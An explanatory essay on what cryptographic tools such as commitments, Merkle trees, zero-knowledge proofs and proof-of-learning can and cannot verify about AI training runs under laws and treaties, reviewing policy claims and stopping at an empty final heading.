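# Overestimating what cryptography can verify about AI training

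## Cryptographic tools and the questions AI agreements ask of them

Cryptographic verification of AI training uses mathematical proofs, encrypted computation and digitally signed records to check what a developer did when it made an AI model. People who draft AI laws and treaties often turn to it because it seems to let inspectors check a developer's work without learning its secrets. Some of them overestimate it by assuming that a proof establishes facts it does not cover. Sceptics underestimate it when they consider only its cost. Judging a given proposal takes some knowledge of how developers train models, what each tool does, and which facts an agreement needs someone to check.

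### Training runs and the rules attached to them

An AI model of the kind that these rules concern is a very large set of numbers, its weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, say) into an output. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The weights start at random values. The developer's computers draw a small batch of examples from the training data and calculate the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs on that batch are from the right ones. They then calculate the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Each weight moves a little way in the opposite direction:

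Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇Lᵢ₋₁

Here Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, ∇Lᵢ₋₁ for the gradient of the average loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. Each such update is called a step and starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a run forms a chain. Developers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints or snapshots, so that they can restart after a crash. Several verification schemes rely on these copies.

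*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for checking compliance with training rules, describes a large run as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, through thousands or millions of updates. A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of number used for a model's weights. Shavit gives the speed of an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, as 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes about 3,640 chip-days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 116,000 chip-days, or 317 chips for a year, and more in practice because no developer keeps every chip fully busy.

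The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, gives several reasons why a lawmaker would pick this number. The most capable models need computing power ("compute"), the data centres that supply it are big enough to find, it can be measured, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Compute is also a fair, though rough, indicator of what a model will be able to do. It does not indicate the model's purpose because, as Shavit points out, a beneficial model and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

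The European Union's AI Act has the best-known threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a model with such capabilities is classed as one "with systemic risk". The Commission can also put a model in this class on other grounds, and it can move the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. It says the threshold should capture the most advanced models, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover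 or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A notification still relies on the provider's own calculation, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board remarks that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. A treaty's rules could also depend on much more than a total. Shavit's list of properties that a rule might use includes the contents of the training data, the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the finished model's scores on agreed tests.

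### What rivals want from a check

Within one country, a regulator can demand documents and punish lies. Rival states have less evidence about each other. All of them might prefer more testing, or no dangerous models at all, and still race because none can see whether the others are holding back. When a journalist asked US Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, since China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes him as evidence that one-sided restraint is contested.

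Arms control usually relies on inspection. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random. Inspecting an AI model is riskier than counting missiles, because an inspector who reads the model's weights can copy them and so obtain the model itself. The files needed as evidence are largely the same files that must be kept secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that states have historically insisted on verification methods that protect security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. AI companies have many of both in their weights, algorithms and user data.

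So negotiators have a strong reason to like cryptography. In its literature, a prover makes a claim about its computation and a verifier checks the claim. In an AI agreement, the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body. Cryptographers do not assume that the prover is honest. Shavit's prover, for example, would break the rule if it could still appear compliant. Ideally, the prover keeps its weights, data and code private, and the verifier can check the claim without having to trust the prover.

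### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Most of the tools start from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a very different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash.

A hash can serve as a commitment, a short fingerprint that a prover publishes now so that it cannot swap the data later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs: binding, meaning the prover cannot match it to different data, and hiding, meaning the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash is binding but hides the data poorly when an outsider can guess the file, since the outsider can hash the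 guess and compare. The common remedy is to mix a secret random value into the file before hashing.

Verification proposals often use commitments. Shavit proposes that a chip's built-in software hash the slice of weights in its memory at random moments, so that an inspector can later demand the weights behind the hash. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their verifier receives only the hashes, and can later challenge the prover to send the underlying data to a secure facility for checking. In both cases, the developer can't change the data undetected once it has been hashed, but the hash doesn't show that the data is true, so a developer can still commit to a false training log.

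A training set may have billions of items, and a verifier may want to look at one of them. A Merkle tree lets the prover show that the item was in the set without revealing the others. The prover hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. The prover then publishes the root. To show later that an item was in the set, the prover hands over the item and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the root and check it against the published one. This takes 20 neighbouring hashes for a million items and 30 for a billion.

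### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment reveals at least part of the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines it as a proof that conveys no knowledge beyond the correctness of the proposition. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) calls this property remarkable. It sounds impossible at first, so a worked case may help.

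Suppose a prover claims to know a secret number x such that 5^x, on division by 23, leaves the remainder 8. (The secret is 6, since 5^6 = 15,625 = 679 × 23 + 8.) With numbers this small anyone can find x by trying. With suitable numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers. The two parties then play rounds of a game:

1. The prover picks a fresh random number r, say 3, and sends the remainder of 5^r, here 10.
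2. The verifier flips a coin and asks either for r or for x + r. (Sums wrap round at 22, so that their size gives no hint of x.)
3. If the question was r, the prover sends 3, and the verifier checks that 5^3 leaves 10. If it was the sum, the prover sends 9, and the verifier checks that 5^9 leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

Any proof of this type must have three properties, and the game has all of them. The first is completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true claim always convinces an honest verifier. The game is complete because a prover who knows x can answer either question.

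Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. A prover who could answer both questions about the same r could subtract one answer from the other and obtain x. So a prover who does not know x can prepare for at most one question, and half the time the coin flip selects the other. The probability of a cheating prover passing 20 rounds is about one in a million, and the verifier can make it as small as it likes by adding rounds.

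The last property, zero knowledge, means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Anyone can forge the record of a round by choosing the question first. A forger can decide that the question will be the sum, pick 4 as the answer, and work backwards to an opening message of 12. The record passes the check because 12 × 8 = 96 and 5^4 = 625 both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, and the forger didn't need x to write it. A genuine record looks just the same, so it cannot contain information about x either. The verifier in a live round is still right to believe the prover, because the prover sent the opening message before the coin was tossed.

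Cryptographers call the private values behind a claim, here x, the witness. Balan and colleagues stress the difference between proving that a witness exists and proving that one knows it. There are more 257-bit strings than 256-bit hashes, so two such strings must share a hash under SHA-256, a standard hash function. Proving that such a pair exists is therefore trivial, but proving that one knows such a pair would be a remarkable result. They also note that many modern systems are non-interactive, meaning that the prover sends a single message which any number of verifiers can check, and that many are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Purists call the latter "arguments", but most people, including Balan and colleagues, call them "proofs" too.

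The method also works for claims other than number puzzles, such as the claim that committed final weights result from running a given training program on committed data. The witness would include the data, the starting weights and the intermediate results of every step, so producing the proof would take far more computation than the training itself. The verifier would learn only that the claim is true.

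### Other tools in the proposals

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting them. A client can send encrypted numbers to a data centre, which adds and multiplies them and returns an encrypted result that only the client can read. This hides the data from whoever runs the machines, but by itself it gives the client no evidence that they ran the agreed program.

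In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Three developers could learn the total compute they used last year while each kept its own figure private. The total is calculated from whatever figures they enter, whether or not those figures are true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of treaty mechanisms, uses the similar phrase "multiparty control" for a different idea, in which a large run can start only after every party has signed its approval.

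Proof-of-learning is a record of a training run that includes checkpoints and a list of the data used at each step. A verifier re-executes steps of its choice and compares the results with the record. Jia and colleagues devised it for resolving disputes over who owns a model and for checking work done by untrusted machines, and it later appeared in treaty proposals. It shows that the checked steps lead from one saved state to the next. It keeps little secret, since whoever replays a step needs the weights and the data. According to the 2026 survey, Shavit therefore proposes running the replay on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

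Remote attestation comes from hardware security. A chip holds a private key and uses it to sign a report of its identity and the software it has loaded. Nobody can feasibly forge the signature without the key, so as long as the key stays secret, the report shows what software the chip started with. It need not reveal any weights or data.

### Declared and undeclared computation

An agreement on AI training poses two rather different questions, and much of the overestimation comes from answering one and taking the other as settled. Baker and colleagues separate them. Their framework requires organisations to declare, confidentially, the large computing clusters that they own and what they use them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, and a large use is what such a cluster does over several months. The verifier then has to check that the declared uses are compliant, and that there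 are no undeclared ones. Each of these tasks has two parts:

- The declarations are accurate: the prover did train the model, or run it, in the way it reports.
- What the prover declared keeps to the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a prohibited dataset.
- The declared clusters did no large-scale work besides what the prover reported.
- There are no large clusters that the prover left out altogether.

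If all four hold, every large use of compute is compliant. Other researchers have adopted this division. Cankaya and colleagues use it to define the scope of their work, which covers the accuracy of declarations and unreported work in known clusters, but not hidden clusters.

A zero-knowledge proof or a proof-of-learning belongs to the first half of this list. It covers only a computation that the prover has chosen to put forward, so however rigorous it is, it cannot rule out a second run in another building. Baker and colleagues argue that strength in one part of a verification regime does not make up for weakness in another. A prover who wants to cheat will pick the part where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest part. They add that a prover might commit a small violation in a declared cluster and another in a hidden one, each below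 the size that the verifier looks for, which together make a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at, for instance, half of the threshold in the rule.

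## What proposals and their reviewers have said cryptography can do

Almost no one who writes about AI agreements claims that cryptography alone could verify them. Most of the strong claims are single sentences in texts that later qualify them, so a reader who remembers only the claim expects too much of cryptography.

### Claims in articles, briefs and startups

In *AI Verification*, an article for the security-policy site Lawfare, Harack (2026) makes perhaps the strongest claim in the recent policy literature. He describes techniques by which one party runs code on its private data and shows another party only the result. He writes that the other party "can be certain that the correct code was run against the correct data". He concludes that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets, and that this kind of verification is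 already possible for AI.

Harack's example is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The parties inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks the same approach could work at scale today. The approach relies on hardware that can keep a computation secret. Recent NVIDIA chips, for example, have a feature called confidential computing that shields a running program and its data from everyone else, including the machine's owner. Harack introduces these techniques as the result of decades of work in cryptography and computer science, but much of the certainty in his example depends on trusting the hardware.

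Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but its makers did not design it with great powers in mind as attackers, and he thinks it might be "foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China breaking it. For state secrets, he proposes a system that nobody has built yet. The prover's machines would produce commitments while they compute, and the prover would later bring the committed data for checking to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He expects a complete version to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

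Harack's claim depends on what "correct" means. A verifier can learn that the agreed code ran on the data the prover supplied, but this doesn't show that the data came from the real training run. To establish that, Harack's scheme requires hardware that generates the commitments in a way the verifier finds credible, and most of the difficulty is in meeting this requirement. He also suggests that developers could show regulators that their models will not lie in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. A verified computation could show only that a model passed a particular test for lying.

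The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more careful. It considers current methods for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for convincing other parties, but thinks outsiders could verify some things today or soon, including the amount of compute a developer uses and the origin of its training data. In its brief, the Board describes cryptography as a possible way to make audit trails hard to falsify. Since sophisticated on-chip methods would take a few years, the Board wants verification to begin with other techniques, "including cryptographic audit trails and/or self-reporting". A cryptographic audit trail resembles self-reporting in that the developer still writes the entries. The Board found no consensus on hardware that rival states could rely on. Experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

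*These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023), a Fortune article, quotes a note that Daniel Shorr wrote before he co-founded Modulus Labs, a zero-knowledge startup: "Cryptography is the only mechanism for keeping these powerful algorithms accountable." Weiss also interviewed Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who had built a zero-knowledge proof for Twitter's ranking algorithm. Twitter had published the algorithm's code but not the weights. Kang said such a proof would let auditors "tell with certainty that Twitter, for example, did the right thing". The proof would show only that a ranking came from running the published code with a fixed set of hidden weights, and it would be just as valid if those weights buried some people's posts.

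Kang also cautioned that zero-knowledge proofs were no panacea, and described his job as building technology that would matter in five to ten years. Weiss adds that proofs for complex models would take a great deal of computing power. Products at the time were modest. Modulus Labs, for example, was writing proofs for a video game so that players could check that the AI fighter in a bout was the one its owner had trained. All of this concerns inference, the running of a finished model, and nobody in the article claims to be able to prove how a large model was trained.

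### What the reviewers concluded

Researchers who surveyed the options for governments have mostly been less optimistic. As early as 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs. He left provably secure and efficient ways of checking a training record to future work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate a long list of mechanisms and conclude that the vast majority are not ready. They rate feasibility "high" if they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if the mechanism needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. Their timelines cover design and implementation and assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11. They call these assumptions very optimistic and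 have low confidence in most of the estimates. They add that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, for instance to inspectors. They largely left the argument that a data centre has too few unexplained chip-hours left to hide a violation to a then-unpublished paper by Baker and colleagues.

Harack's article draws on a longer report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The report sorts possible agreements by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after those five years. The report makes several worst-case assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence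 services will use AI for secret work which treaties may have to cover. The article's "already possible" refers to easier cases, such as a regulator examining a commercial model. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the article could easily think that "already possible" applies to treaties too.

The two most recent assessments are both by Ansari. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from five months earlier, rates hardware mechanisms. Both papers use four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. The September paper defines "near-term" as roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" as roughly five to ten.

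The table lists the ratings relevant to cryptography. Confidential computing relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip. A FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a tamper-resistant enclosure in which a separate secure processor monitors an AI chip.

| Option | Source | Rating | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning and other proofs of training | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Requires R&D | 6 to 8+ years, including deployment |
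| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Ansari | Requires R&D | Roughly 5 to 10 years |
| Cryptographically attested test results | Ansari | Requires R&D | Roughly 5 to 10 years |
| Signing and similar operations on the chip | Scher and Thiergart | Medium | 1 to 3 years |
| Remote attestation | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against hostile states | None given |
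| Trusted execution environments, general | Scher and Thiergart | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Trusted execution environments, AI accelerators at governance grade | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Requires R&D | None given |
| Trusted execution environments, inference | Ansari | Near-term | Roughly 2 to 3 years |
| FlexHEG | Scher and Thiergart | Medium | 2 to 5 years |
| FlexHEG | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Requires R&D | 6 to 8+ years, including deployment |
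| Signatures from all parties before a run can start | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Speculative | None given |
| Any scheme for rules on data-centre computation | Harack and colleagues | Not verifiable today | Verifiable after 5 years of serious effort |

Neither of Ansari's lists has an entry for homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation.

Some of the disagreements in the table are smaller than they look. The longer timeline for FlexHEGs includes four extra years for new chips to spread, while Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could retrofit one version to existing chips. Trusted execution environments do better for inference partly because a training run spans hundreds or thousands of chips and, according to the April paper, the available GPU versions are limited to one chip at a time.

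The figure of six to eight years for proofs of training deserves less trust, because it rests on an estimate of how long chip firms would need to develop on-chip mechanisms and get them into wide use. The figure has some relevance, since part of Shavit's scheme runs in a chip's firmware, but a proof that is computed by ordinary software after training doesn't require a new generation of chips. The two taxonomies are also not two independent opinions. For the September paper, a second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

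The favourable grade "currently deployable" can also mislead. In the September paper, it means that some large provider already uses the underlying technology. It doesn't measure how well the full mechanism would resist cheating. Ansari gives that grade to cryptographic signatures on a model's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software. Two of the four providers examined offer these signatures, which let a provider recognise its own output when a customer sends it back. There is no version yet that outsiders could check on their own.

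### Doubts that rest on cost

Texts on verifying AI computation that mention zero-knowledge proofs almost always include a warning that the proofs require too much computation. Shavit gave that warning in 2023, and so did Weiss. In September 2026, Ansari found that none of the four providers offered such proofs, and described the computing overhead for the largest models as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". The specialists were therefore aware of this limit. These few documents can't show how common overestimation is, but the reviewers make more modest claims about cryptography than those in the articles. The difference seems to depend more on the kind of text than on expertise, since Harack wrote both kinds.

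The warning is fair, since one estimate puts the overhead of proving a training run at a factor of about 500,000. But overhead is a weak reason for scepticism because it can fall. A paper of June 2026 argues that proofs become feasible if the prover only has to prove random samples of its work. Even with no overhead, Kang's auditors wouldn't know whether Twitter's ranking was fair, and Harack's verifier would still need a reason to believe that the data came from the real run. A sceptic who had objected only to the overhead would then have no objection left, and might accept a treaty clause that the proof doesn't support.

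A focus on cost can also lead reviewers to neglect other questions. Ansari grades every mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent, which combine four roles (such as developer or user) with three levels of capability. Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as inadequate against three of them and not applicable to the other nine, even though such proofs are designed to defeat a lying provider. The grade presumably reflects that the proofs are too expensive to produce for a large model, in which case it repeats the review's judgment about cost.

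### Four kinds of overclaim

The claims above go wrong, or could go wrong in a careless summary, in four ways that call for different checks.

Some summaries overstate what a proof establishes, replacing a precise relation between committed values with a broader conclusion such as "did the right thing." Harack's suggestion that developers could show their training data to be free of dangerous knowledge has the same problem. Somebody would first have to write a program to classify knowledge as dangerous or not, and the proof would cover only that program's output.

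One way to underestimate the overhead of cryptographic proofs is to assume that what works for a small model is available for a large one. In 2023, Weiss reported the startups' view that OpenAI could prove, without revealing the weights, that its chatbot had written a given poem. More than three years later, OpenAI was among the providers in Ansari's survey that offered no such proof. The opposite error is to multiply the overhead by an entire training run without considering that a verifier might need proofs of only a small part.

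People confuse what cryptographic tools do partly because the phrase "privacy-preserving" covers both hiding data and verifying a computation, which are different jobs. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, hides data but does not verify the computation. Even careful authors such as Scher and Thiergart use the vocabulary loosely. They write of observing chips "in a zero-knowledge manner", meaning that no sensitive information leaks. The tool they have in mind is a FlexHEG, whose guarantees depend on its enclosure and processor, whereas a reader who knows "zero-knowledge" from cryptography might expect a mathematical proof.

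The remaining overclaims concern the physical world. Cryptography works on numbers, but an agreement is about chips and buildings, so verifiers need a way to connect a committed value to the machine that produced it and a separate way to rule out machines that produced no commitments. Harack and colleagues note that a state can demonstrate a capability by using it, but may need a great deal of evidence of several kinds to show that it lacks one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions renting computing capacity in another country as a simpler way around some hardware checks.

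## Writing out exactly what a proof would certify

Suppose a treaty requires a developer to prove that "this model was trained on licensed data with under 10^26 FLOP". Before any proof system can use that sentence, someone has to rewrite it as a relation, a list of conditions that a computer can check. The proof then covers only those conditions. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of the resources such proofs require, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) write that a valid proof certifies that "the encoded relation holds". So a reader who has the relation can judge much of a proposal without knowing which proof system it uses.

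### From a policy sentence to a relation

A relation R(x, w) takes public inputs x, which the prover and verifier both see, and a witness w. The usual kind of zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows some w for which R(x, w) holds. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with a method of training decision trees, uses a typical relation for proofs of training. The prover must know a dataset D and a model M such that M = Train(D) and both match the published commitments.

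The treaty sentence needs a longer relation. In one possible version, the public inputs are a commitment to the final weights, a commitment to the dataset, the model's architecture, the training program, the number of steps T, and a list of public keys that belong to organisations entitled to license data. The witness contains the dataset, the weights W₀ to W_T, the random seed, a signed licence for every item, and the secret random values in the commitments. R holds if all of these conditions do:

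| Words in the sentence | Condition in R |
|---|---|
| "this model" | The first commitment opens to W_T. |
| "was trained" | W₀ follows from the seed, and each Wᵢ is what the program computes from Wᵢ₋₁ and batch i. |
| "on … data" | The second commitment opens to D, and every batch comes from D. |
| "licensed" | Every item in D has a signature that is valid under a key on the list. |
| "under 10^26 FLOP" | T × (FLOP per step) < 10^26. |

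The last condition calculates compute by multiplying the step count by a formula, rather than measuring it. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion weights then needs 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, and reaches the limit after about 41.7 trillion tokens. The verifier can do this calculation on paper, and needs the proof only to know that T steps lead from W₀ to W_T. The calculation leaves out the compute used for abandoned runs, small experiments, and any other model that wrote some of the training text. The treaty's drafters have to decide whether to count that compute before anyone can write R.

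"Licensed" is harder, because a computer can't tell from a text whether its owner agreed to anything. The table uses a signature as a stand-in. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues describe another option, ZKAudit, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The developer first proves that it trained the committed weights on the committed dataset. An outsider then sends an audit function F, a program that takes the data and weights as input, and the developer runs it and proves that the output is correct. They suggest that F could look for copyrighted works. F would need an explicit test, such as comparison with a list of works.

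The public inputs can also reveal information that developers want to keep secret. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and Balan and colleagues note that proofs of training generally don't hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. They suggest a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue certificates. That might work inside one country, but a rival state would have to take the certificate on trust.

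### Some run, this run, no other run

Someone who hears that a developer "proved how it trained the model" could take this to mean any of three things:

- Some training run exists that leads to these weights.
- This run took place, and the weights came from it.
- No other run took place.

A proof of the relation above establishes that a run exists and that the prover knows all its intermediate values. How useful this is depends on the condition on the starting weights, W₀. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a fake record is easy to make if the prover can choose W₀ freely, because it can declare the finished weights to be the starting weights. Deriving W₀ from a random seed prevents this. But ZKAudit also allows a run to start from a public pre-trained model, in which case the proof covers only the training done after that point.

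Even with a proper start, the weights might have come from a different run. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines developers' claims to have removed someone's data from a model. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient, so a dishonest developer can replace each batch in its training record that contains a forbidden item with one that lacks the item but moves the weights almost identically. Thudi and colleagues did this with standard models and datasets. They concluded that even a full record of the weights during training cannot formally prove that the developer did not use a given item.

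This result is less damaging than it sounds. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that if the replacement's gradient has to match the original within a tolerance ε, the volume of suitable data points is at most on the order of ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 100, a tolerance ten times tighter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10^50. A forger can still search for such points deliberately, but they would look odd, and an auditor could find them with statistical tests. The paper also cites Baluta and colleagues, who found exact forgery unrealistic in fixed-point arithmetic. ZKAudit uses such arithmetic and requires each step to match exactly, so a near miss would fail.

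The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof, however, never sees the data and so can't run those statistical tests. The tests would have to be part of R. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes a similar approach and proposes defences for zero-knowledge proofs against two known forging methods.

Another defence is to make the run's random seed depend on the data. Choi and colleagues hash every item in the dataset, hash those hashes together with a short number the developer picks, and use the result as the seed for the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item then gives a completely different run. They don't claim their protocol is provably secure. This defence also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until training is under way.

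ZKAudit sets the order of the training data using timestamped public random bits, which the developer obtains after committing to the dataset. Nobody could have known the order before the bits were released, so a run in that order must have started after their release, and it must have ended before the developer published its commitment to the final weights. If forgery is infeasible, a proof with both dates comes close to establishing that this run took place, but it doesn't show which chips were used.

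A proof of every training step rules out extra training inside the declared run, because each set of weights must follow exactly from the previous set and a declared batch. It can't rule out a separate run, and adding conditions to R doesn't help, because R takes only inputs that the prover supplies. To rule out a separate run, the verifier needs an account of what all the relevant chips were doing.

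A rule's wording determines what a proof of compliance must show. The rule "No party shall train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP" covers every run that a party might have made. Proving the statement "This model was trained with under 10^26 FLOP" for one model, or even for a hundred, doesn't show compliance with that rule, because each proof covers only one model's history.

### The source-integrity gap

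Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses the term "source-integrity gap" for a problem that affects almost every use of these proofs. In the paper's example, an AI agent at a trading firm proves that a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. The proof applies to the amount the agent committed to, but doesn't show that this matches the client's records. An agent that commits to a smaller number can therefore produce a valid proof even when the client's order is over the limit.

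Research on proofs of training has, from early on, left open whether the training data is genuine. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), which used hashes to check a training run afterwards, concedes that the method "only guarantees that the data provided were actually used". In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) propose proofs about how well a model will perform on new data. They assume that somebody has authenticated the committed dataset, say that this is consistent with the literature on proofs of training, and exclude forged datasets from the attacks they consider. That is a reasonable way to divide up a research problem, but under a treaty the government supplying the proof may also be the one that forged the dataset.

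The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists ZKAudit among systems that prove "provenance or higher-level audit properties over committed data/model artifacts". ZKAudit's proof traces the weights back to a committed dataset but does not trace the data to its owner, although someone who remembers only the word "provenance" might think it does.

In the licensing example, a developer that fills in the "licensed" field itself could exploit the gap by writing "yes" for every file, even if some files are unlicensed, and then proving that every entry is "yes". Signatures from rights-holders are much better. Balan and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues proposed them for proofs of fine-tuning, in which the prover shows that it knows valid signatures for its committed inputs. But a signature shows only that someone with a certain key signed a certain file. A company on the list might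 sign books that it doesn't own, or the developer might control one of the companies.

Processing data also breaks signatures. Under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media come from, a camera can sign each photo it takes, but the signature no longer matches once someone crops or resizes the photo. Developers filter and convert nearly all their data before training. Researchers have built proofs that an edited photo comes from a signed original through permitted edits, and a similar proof would have to cover the whole preparation of a training set. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found that existing pipelines did not make this preparation fully verifiable, and they knew of no system that linked every stage from raw data to a model's answers.

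Laundering the data through another model is harder to stop. Suppose a developer trains a first model on pirated books without declaring it, then has that model write several trillion tokens of text. The developer signs the text as its own work and trains a second model on it. The second model meets every condition in the table. Its licences satisfy R, and its FLOP count excludes the first model's training. A stricter relation could require proof that a committed model produced any machine-written text, and proof of how the developer trained that model, but the developer could avoid this requirement by claiming that people wrote the text.

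Commitments made after the fact are the easiest of these problems to fix. Suppose a developer trains on everything it can find, deletes the pirated books from its records, and commits to what is left. If R covers only the licences, the developer can still produce a valid proof. If R also covers the training steps, the developer has to find a run on the remaining data that ends in exactly the same weights, which is the kind of forgery that Dixit and colleagues consider difficult. A treaty that requires only "a proof that the training data are licensed" doesn't specify which of these relations must be proved.

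### A proof of training without the training

The name of a system is a poor guide to its relation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, present what their title calls a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, for example the loss on a piece of text, and a range of acceptable values. The developer translates the model's architecture and the objective into a form suitable for proofs.
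2. The developer commits to the weights θ.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences S and send them over.
4. The developer runs the model on S, obtains the value v, and proves that v is correct for the committed weights.

The relation is v = L(f(S)), where f is the model with weights θ and L is the objective. The public inputs are the architecture, the objective, the sequences S, the commitment and the value v. The witness consists of the weights and the intermediate results of running the model. A version that compares two models adds a second set of weights. Neither version includes the training data, starting weights or update steps. A developer that had stolen the weights from a competitor, or had trained on pirated books with ten times the permitted compute, could give an equally valid proof. So zkLLMPoT supports none of the three statements about runs.

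Liang and colleagues openly state that their protocol "does not bind full backpropagation" (the calculation of gradients during training), and in their ethics statement they warn against reading a certificate as a guarantee of the model's provenance. They also accurately call it a certificate of training outcomes. But elsewhere they describe their relation as "the definition of model training", and in their main table they compare the protocol's performance with that of systems that prove individual updates. Someone who looked only at the title and the table could conclude that proofs of training now work for models with billions of weights. A longer training run doesn't require more computation to prove, because the relation doesn't cover the run. The reported times are also sums of separate measurements on synthetic numbers, rather than times for a complete proof.

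The scheme is a rather good test of what a model can do, because the developer has to commit to the weights before seeing the sequences and so can't tune them to the test. The scores can also provide some evidence about training. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so an auditor could check whether a supposedly specialised model performs like one. An auditor who suspects piracy could measure the loss on passages from a particular book, since an unusually low value suggests that the model has memorised them. A normal value doesn't clear the developer, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

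Systems that prove each update certify a much stronger relation. Kaizen, which Liang and colleagues use as a comparison, proves complete training steps, including the gradients, for an image network of about 10 million weights. Xia and colleagues describe two systems for larger models, VeriLoRA and VFT, that prove steps of low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model fixed. VeriLoRA has handled models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and VFT can combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate for a whole run. These proofs bind the update to committed data, but they take the original model as an input. The relation therefore leaves out that model's training, which usually accounts for most of the compute that a rule about total FLOP would count.

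### Whose score is it?

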